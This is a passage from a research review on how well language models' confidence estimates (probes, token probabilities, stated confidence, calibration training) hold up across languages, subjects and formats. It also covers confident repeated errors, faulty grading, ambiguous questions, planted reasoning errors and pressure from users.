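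A simpler kind of probe, built from the average activations for right and wrong answers, ranked answers best in Japanese, with an AUROC of 0.83, but it scored only 0.65 in Spanish. In Japanese, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.81 and stated confidence 0.67. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the French probe in the table. Kyriakou and colleagues, like Stacey and colleagues, found the most useful information in the middle layers. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) also reports that intermediate layers give better-calibrated confidence across languages than the final layer.

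Training in one language can damage calibration in another. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to follow instructions, using standard datasets dominated by widely used languages. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages, measuring confidence by the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options. In Yoruba, which was absent from the fine-tuning data, the models became more confident but no more accurate.

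The effect of fine-tuning on calibration varied widely. On the 42-language test, one fine-tuning dataset raised Gemma 2 2B's average accuracy from 32.6% to 37.2% but also raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.051 to 0.317. Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose from 0.023 to about 0.07. Mistral 7B's average ECE fell from 0.150 to about 0.13 on a second, 29-language test, although Huang and colleagues describe worse calibration as a consistent effect.

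The study's remedy is label smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the probability of each token in the examples towards 100%, whereas label smoothing spreads a small share of the target probability, here 10%, evenly over the whole vocabulary. This discourages extreme confidence everywhere, so it needs no data in Yoruba. It reduced Gemma's ECE from 0.317 to 0.044 and left accuracy almost unchanged. The study measured option probabilities, so it doesn't show how label smoothing affects the confidence a model states.

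### Whether trained confidence carries over

Steyvers and colleagues tested this for stated confidence. They trained GPT-4.1 mini on a mix of exam questions, grade-school maths and trivia, then tested it on three unfamiliar sets. They also trained a version on two tasks at once, rating a single answer and choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right. In the table, "ratings" means training on the first task alone:

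| Test questions | AUROC, before | AUROC, ratings | AUROC, both tasks | ECE, before | ECE, ratings | ECE, both tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

On new subjects, training on ratings raised AUROC by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 on familiar ones. ECE fell by only 0.03, compared with 0.57. The difference in ECE improvement exaggerates the problem, because the untrained model was so overconfident on the familiar sets that it had much more room to improve there. ECE after training is a fairer guide. It was 0.04 to 0.08 on familiar subjects and 0.18 to 0.20 on new ones, and on common misconceptions it was worse than before training. The model trained with RLCR was also much less well calibrated on unfamiliar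 question sets.

Training transferred less well to a new format than to a new subject. Training on ratings didn't improve comparisons, and training on comparisons didn't improve ratings. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two as separate routines, not as two ways of reporting one underlying uncertainty. Joint training improved ratings in both models they tested, but in Llama 3.1 70B it made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone.

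The training target also affects transfer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* describes training a model first on the agreement among its own answers, then on 1,000 graded ones. On unfamiliar exam subjects, this worked better than training on graded answers alone. This result matches the earlier finding that semantic entropy probes, which learn from the variation in a model's answers, transferred better than correctness probes. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that calibration collapsed on chemistry questions after training on software tool use with ordinary self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. A version that used success rates from sampled attempts as the confidence targets transferred much better.

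The same work found that later training can erase a model's calibration while leaving its skills intact, as when the researchers trained a model on tool use and then on chemistry. Developers who fine-tune a calibrated model for a new purpose therefore can't assume that its stated confidence is still reliable, even if its answers are as good as before.

### Prompting varies without any training

A prompt that asks a model for its confidence isn't fitted to any subject, but the model's calibration depends heavily on the questions. Before Steyvers and colleagues trained it, GPT-4.1 mini mostly gave confidences of 85%, 90% or 95%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 on common misconceptions and 0.75 on grade-school maths, largely because its confidence stayed about the same while its accuracy changed.

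Stated confidence varies less across subjects in how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 on 1,500 exam questions in six groups of subjects. The average AUROC for this ranking was 0.750 for applied and professional subjects, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. Question difficulty doesn't explain these differences in any simple way, since the models were least accurate on the applied group.

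Individual models can depart much further from these averages. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, although its run covered only 981 questions. Most per-subject profiles are too noisy to rely on. When Cacioli split the questions in half at random, the median correlation between a model's profiles on the two halves was only 0.16.

Format mattered for prompting too. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. Their scores on that test did not correlate with how well their stated confidence ranked their answers to the exam questions. The two tests used different questions, so format may not be the only cause.

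Other results suggest that subjects matter less for ranking. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), accuracy fell as models got smaller and questions more specialised, but the models' confidence ranked answers about equally well. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini's calibration was similar across most subjects but clearly worse in law and engineering. The probability of the model's chosen option followed the same pattern, so the cause is more likely to be those subjects than asking the model for its confidence.

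### Probes against trained confidence after a shift

Comparing methods after a change of subject or task requires training them on the same data and testing them on the same new questions. Damani and colleagues did this and found that RLCR ranked answers on unfamiliar datasets much better than a linear probe. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, got the opposite result. While Qwen3 models learned maths by reinforcement learning, the researchers saved the models' activations and the grades for their answers, then used them to train a small separate network to predict correctness. On maths with Qwen3-8B, this network had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.857 for RLCR and 0.831 for DCPO. Its lead was larger on factual questions, although every method may have got worse.

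The two probes had little in common. Damani and colleagues used a linear classifier, while Ni and colleagues used a four-layer network trained on about 40,000 problems, including errors the model made early in training. Their network beat one of the same design trained only on the finished model's answers, and that lead grew on factual questions too. The reversal is therefore better evidence about how researchers build and train a probe than about probing in general.

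The distance between the training and test questions can matter more than any of these choices. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes transferred between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but gave no consistent benefit when moved between factual recall, logic and maths. A claim that a method "generalises" therefore means little without the distance and the scores of both an untrained baseline on the same questions and a version trained on the new subject. Only losses that remain after these comparisons, such as the French probe's 0.23 in Japanese, can fairly count against a probe or a fine-tuned model. Sequence probability avoids such losses because it has nothing to refit, but it ranks answers without giving a usable probability that any one of them is right.

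## Failures that all three approaches share

Confidence estimates can also fail on familiar subjects. Sometimes a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer with high stated confidence and high token probabilities. Graded examples only partly solve this problem.

### Confident false beliefs

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They counted an error as self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 15 samples agreed with it. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer other errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of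 the mistakes.

The researchers then measured how well different methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Science, repeated errors | Science, other errors | Trivia, repeated errors | Trivia, other errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
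| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Same-dataset probe plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that showed no variation. The probes did best of the methods that used only Llama, but they had an advantage in the tests on repeated errors because their training data contained no other kind of wrong answer.

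Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, included stated confidence. They counted an error as high-confidence if its score was above the average for the model's correct answers. These are the shares of errors on trivia questions that met this condition:

| Model | Error rate | Token probability | Agreement | P(True) | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
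| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8% | 25.5% | 20.1% | 35.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.4% | 32.2% | 53.2% | 77.8% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 48.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 24.7% | 23.4% | 41.9% | 71.9% | 29.8% |

In both families, the larger model stated high confidence in a smaller share of its errors, but the other three measures got worse. When confidence was measured by agreement, high-confidence errors rose from 5.8% of all questions for the smaller Llama model to 9.2% for the larger one, even though the larger model made fewer errors overall.

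An error can meet this condition even when the model is no more confident than usual. If a model states 100% confidence for nine out of ten correct answers and 50% for the tenth, the average is 95%, so every error with a stated confidence of 100% counts. The shares therefore measure how often the model is as confident in an error as it typically is in a correct answer.

High-confidence errors were also harder to remove. Xu and colleagues prompted models to decline questions they couldn't answer, fine-tuned them to replace wrong answers with "I don't know", and asked them to reconsider their answers. Each time, the models kept a larger share of their high-confidence errors than of their other errors. However, neither study tested how these errors respond to calibration training, which teaches a model to state calibrated probabilities rather than to decline questions.

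A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it is able to answer the question correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models had answered correctly six times out of six and put an extra instruction before each one. When the instruction asked for truthful and accurate responses, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across the models and types of instruction, 3% to 14% of the answers became wrong. With realistic instructions, models gave 9% to 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure.

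The researchers also compared ways of preventing these confident errors. Prompting methods, such as asking the model to reflect, did worst. Methods based on certainty did somewhat better, and probes did best. Increasing the share of confident errors in a probe's training data to 65% improved the results further, but many errors remained.

### What grades can teach

Graded examples help most when the same kind of mistake recurs. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters calculate figures from company filings. Wang sampled eight more answers to each question and called the original answer confident if all eight agreed with it. On the main set of questions, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong.

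Linear probes detected these errors with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best token-probability measure or P(True). The probes' lead was largest when the model used the right numbers but the wrong operation, and when it got the sign wrong. Reviewers who checked only 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers would catch 45% of its errors if they chose answers by the probe's ranking, compared with 37% using P(True) and 20% choosing at random.

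The probes were weaker than their AUROCs suggest. In a pilot, a probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights reached an AUROC of 0.625, so part of a probe's score comes from surface features of the text. The probes' AUROCs also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang trained them on one set of financial questions and tested them on another.

Other errors look much more like knowledge. Barack Obama has strong links with Chicago, so a model may write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors by blocking the model's attention to the name of the person or thing in the question. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as "associated". In Llama 3 8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors were of this kind.

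A probe on the last token separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.69 in Llama and 0.63 in Mistral 7B. For other errors, the probe's AUROC was 0.93 and 0.92. Token probability had an AUROC of 0.86 and 0.89 for other errors, but was about chance for associated errors. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 1% for those with the fewest.

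Training had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. That was about the same as the 29.5% it wrongly refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for new ones only to 33%. The study didn't test stated confidence.

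A probe or a fine-tuned model learns how often answers with similar activations are right. If wrong operations leave a common pattern in the activations, grades on past answers help identify new errors. But if a false association produces the same kind of activations as a true memory, those grades can't help tell the two apart. If Llama's 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 associated errors were indistinguishable, the best estimate for each would be 3,506/4,912, or 71%. That estimate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors, and a proper scoring rule would reward the model for stating it. In practice the overlap isn't complete, which is why the probes still did better than chance.

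*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some confident errors even when a model is allowed to answer "I don't know". It argues that when memory is limited, the most efficient way to store a set of random facts also gives high confidence to some statements that aren't facts.

Catching a new error that resembles knowledge usually takes information from outside the model. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer, and trained another probe on the second model's activations. This helped because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. When Qwen2.5 72B checked a 7B model's science answers, the best combination of probes gave no weight to the 7B model's own probe. The method can catch errors well, but in that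 case it was an outside check rather than a measure of the 7B model's own uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues found that giving Llama 3.1 8B relevant passages also reduced its high-confidence errors, from 7.3% to 2.6% of trivia questions. Requiring three other models to approve each answer cut these errors to 1.2%, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 69.3% to 31.1%.

### Faulty and missing grades

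Training, probing and any check of a stated percentage all depend on answers being graded correctly. Wang's automatic grader accepted an answer within 2% of the key and allowed for differences of scale, such as 0.15 for 15%. When GPT-5.4-mini regraded 120 answers, its grades matched for 90% of those marked right and 93% of those marked wrong. Some disagreements came from unclear conventions, and Wang estimated that 4% to 6% of the grades were wrong.

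An error rate like this matters more as models improve. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and a grader gets 5% of its grades wrong at random. The grader will mark about 48 right answers as wrong, along with about 47 of the 50 wrong answers. About half of the answers marked wrong will therefore be right. Many of these will look like confident false beliefs, because models tend to be confident and consistent when they are right.

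Making the filter stricter changes the rates researchers report. An earlier study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), removed apparent errors that contained a synonym of the right answer, differed from it by only a few letters or otherwise looked doubtful. This filter removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, but it was deliberately harsh, so many of the removed answers may really have been wrong.

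Faulty grades affect each approach differently. A probe or a fine-tuned model can learn the grader's biases, as happened with the automatic grader that gave low marks to one-word answers. Prompting a model for its confidence involves no training on grades, but grading errors can still distort its score. If half of a model's answers are right and 5% of the grades are wrong at random, even a perfect forecaster will have a measured AUROC of only 0.95.

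Grading answers only as right or wrong also ignores how confidently the model expressed them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) notes that the usual tests don't distinguish a confident error from one that the model qualified appropriately. The qualification may warn readers who might otherwise be misled.

When no answers have been graded, token probabilities and agreement between sampled answers can still be used to estimate uncertainty, but neither is reliable on errors that the model makes every time.

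### Questions without a single right answer

A correct answer may also depend on what the user meant. If someone asks for the capital of Georgia, the answer is Atlanta for the US state and Tbilisi for the country. A model that knows both could give each answer half the time. The semantic entropy would be 0.69, the same as if the model were guessing between two cities for a single country. A stated confidence of 50% would be just as unclear, since the user wouldn't know whether to look up the fact or explain which Georgia they meant.

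Grading answers doesn't resolve the ambiguity in "What is the capital of Georgia?" if the answer key lists only Atlanta. A probe trained on those grades would learn to give "Tbilisi" a low score, and a fine-tuned model would learn to express low confidence in it. A more useful reply would give both answers or ask which Georgia the user meant.

There is less direct evidence on ambiguity than on confident errors. Lin and colleagues used questions with several right answers, and Seo and colleagues looked at incomplete answer keys, but neither study compared all three approaches on questions with more than one meaning.

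Some questions have no right answer because they assume something false, such as the existence of a made-up person. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 questions of this kind. The model invented an answer 69.1% of the time and declined or corrected the question the other 30.9%. Its confidence on ordinary factual questions was close to 100% almost regardless of its accuracy, so the problem wasn't just a reluctance to decline in doubtful cases.

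Two other small models invented answers less often, by 42.7 percentage points for a Gemma model and 56.4 points for a Llama model, so this failure isn't inevitable. These results cover only what the models answered, so they don't show whether a probe or calibration training would catch a false premise.

### An error planted in the working

In multi-step work, detecting an error may not reveal whether the final answer will be wrong. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* tested this on 500 arithmetic problems with two to four steps. In another 900 versions, a program replaced the result of one step with a wrong one and carried the error into any later steps the program had already filled in. Some wrong results were one too high or ten times too large, and others came from using the wrong operation, unit or percentage.

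The researchers trained linear probes to distinguish the altered problems from the originals. In four models, one of them tested both with and without extended reasoning, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.985 to 0.997. Probes trained without examples of one type of planted error still detected that type with an AUROC of at least 0.916. But the same probes had AUROCs of only 0.47 to 0.53 when predicting whether the planted error would make the final answer wrong.

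This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had trained the probes to recognise planted errors, and every problem in the second test contained one. A probe trained to predict whether the model would fail might have done better. The test also had few failures to predict, because it counted a failure only when the model solved the original problem but not the version with the planted error. Without extended reasoning, the models solved only 23% to 31% of the original problems, and planting errors reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy only from 29.1% to 27.9%.

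*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports more encouraging results when models review their own answers. Activations at the line break after an answer predicted which errors the model could correct, while its visible behaviour, including its verdict on the answer, did not. So on at least some tasks, activations can carry information about what the model will do next.

When asked for their confidence, the models in the arithmetic study gave only two values, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both. Without extended reasoning, none of the models expressed any doubt in its 258 replies.

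With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B detected errors internally about as well as before, but it solved only 12.8% of the original problems and 1.2% of those with planted errors. Its replies to the problems with planted errors averaged only about 90 tokens, which is short for extended reasoning, so a length limit may have contributed to the low score.

The researchers also tried acting on the probe's warnings. These are the combined results for Qwen2.5 3B on 65 problems with planted errors:

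| Action after a warning | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous step | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four continuations and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 |

Redoing the step fixed the most answers but broke nearly as many. It fixed seven answers and broke one when the error was a wrong unit, but fixed two and broke four when the error was a wrong percentage. Choosing between continuations was safer, and on Llama 3.1 8B it fixed four answers and broke none. However, it made inference take about ten times as much compute, and the numbers are too small to establish which action is best.

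Redoing the step also reduced the share of problems that triggered a warning, from nearly all to between 32% and 39%, without a matching gain in accuracy. This may be partly because removing a planted error can't help with a problem the model couldn't solve anyway. The experiment involved no fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether trained confidence would do better.

### Finding the faulty step

A reader can't tell from a single confidence level which part of a long answer to check. Suppose a reply makes 20 independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. On average 18 will be right, but the chance that all 20 are right is only 12%. The model's confidence in its reply could refer to either number, and a reader couldn't use either one to find the doubtful claims.

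In their study of Qwen3's reasoning on hard maths problems, Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find where each failed attempt went wrong. They restarted the model from many points in its reasoning, usually 8 or 16 times from each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Treating a success rate of 10% or less as a sign that the model could no longer recover, they sorted the failures into three groups:

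- **Out of reach:** the model could not recover even from the start.
- **Near miss:** the model could still have succeeded from every point they tested.
- **Derailed:** the model could have succeeded at first, but not after a particular step.

A probe trained on final answers gave 81% of the 8B model's derailed attempts at least a 50% chance of being correct, compared with 47% of its near misses. It overrated out-of-reach attempts about as often as derailed ones. The probe was still well calibrated overall, which was possible because most attempts were correct.

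A second probe, trained partly on the success rates from the restarts, reversed this pattern. In comparisons between a derailed attempt and a near miss, the first probe scored the derailed attempt higher 76% of the time, and the second 40% of the time. The probes differed in several other ways, so the training labels may not be the only cause.

Finding the step where an attempt went wrong was harder. The baseline was a rule that always picks a step at the same relative position, fairly late in the attempt. At 4B parameters, a probe trained to find the step didn't beat this rule in any of ten runs. The average of five such probes beat it, but only under one of two training set-ups. At 8B, a different kind of probe did worse than the rule in all five runs.

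The activations may still contain the location. The labels came from only 4 to 16 restarts per point, and two rounds of labelling disagreed about some attempts. For about half of the attempts, the activations recorded for the last step came from an earlier one. A search that used the restarts themselves came within two steps of the right one in 80.4% of derailed attempts. This figure overstates how well such a search would work, because the same restarts had defined the right step.

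The study didn't test whether models can state where their reasoning failed, with or without training. RL-ARC trains a model to state its confidence in its reasoning separately from its answer, but it still produces only one number for the whole chain. A model could give a confidence level for every step or claim, but checking those levels would require grading each step or claim.

### Pressure from users

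A model may be right to lower its confidence when a user disagrees with its answer or suggests a different one. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and users object to 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer is right falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.12), or 57%. If users object equally often to right and wrong answers, the chance should stay at 80%.

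The evidence is mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that praise, criticism and even irrelevant remarks before a question all slightly raised models' stated confidence. The MASK tests pressured models to assert something false, but measured only their assertions, not their confidence. When Xu and colleagues asked models to reconsider, the models were more likely to keep their high-confidence errors than other errors. A user who questions an answer may therefore uncover weak guesses but miss the most convincing mistakes.

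*HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues, tested another kind of pressure. One prompt cast the model as the weaker of two students, who only needed to pass a hard test, and included deliberate spelling mistakes. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered 13.9% of the questions it knew in the harder set, compared with 10.6% with more realistic prompts. For Gemma 2 9B on trivia, the figures were 4.2% and 3.7%. Probes trained on errors from one kind of prompt detected errors from other kinds almost as well, losing less than five percentage points. This is encouraging for probes, but the prompts came before the question, so the study did not test what happens when a user disputes an answer.

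None of the studies described so far measured how a probe's score or a trained model's confidence changes when a user disagrees. Activations computed after the user's message can reflect the objection, so reading them doesn't remove its influence. Lu found that a simple probe tended to favour answers the model endorsed, even when they were wrong. If an objection changes which answer the model endorses, such a probe's score could change too. Models trained to state their confidence have mostly been trained on single questions, so an argument with a user would be unlike most of their training data.

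A direct test of the effect of user pressure would have users object equally often to right and wrong answers, and would measure all three kinds of confidence before and after each objection. Since the objections would carry no information about whether an answer is right, any consistent change in confidence would come from the pressure alone.
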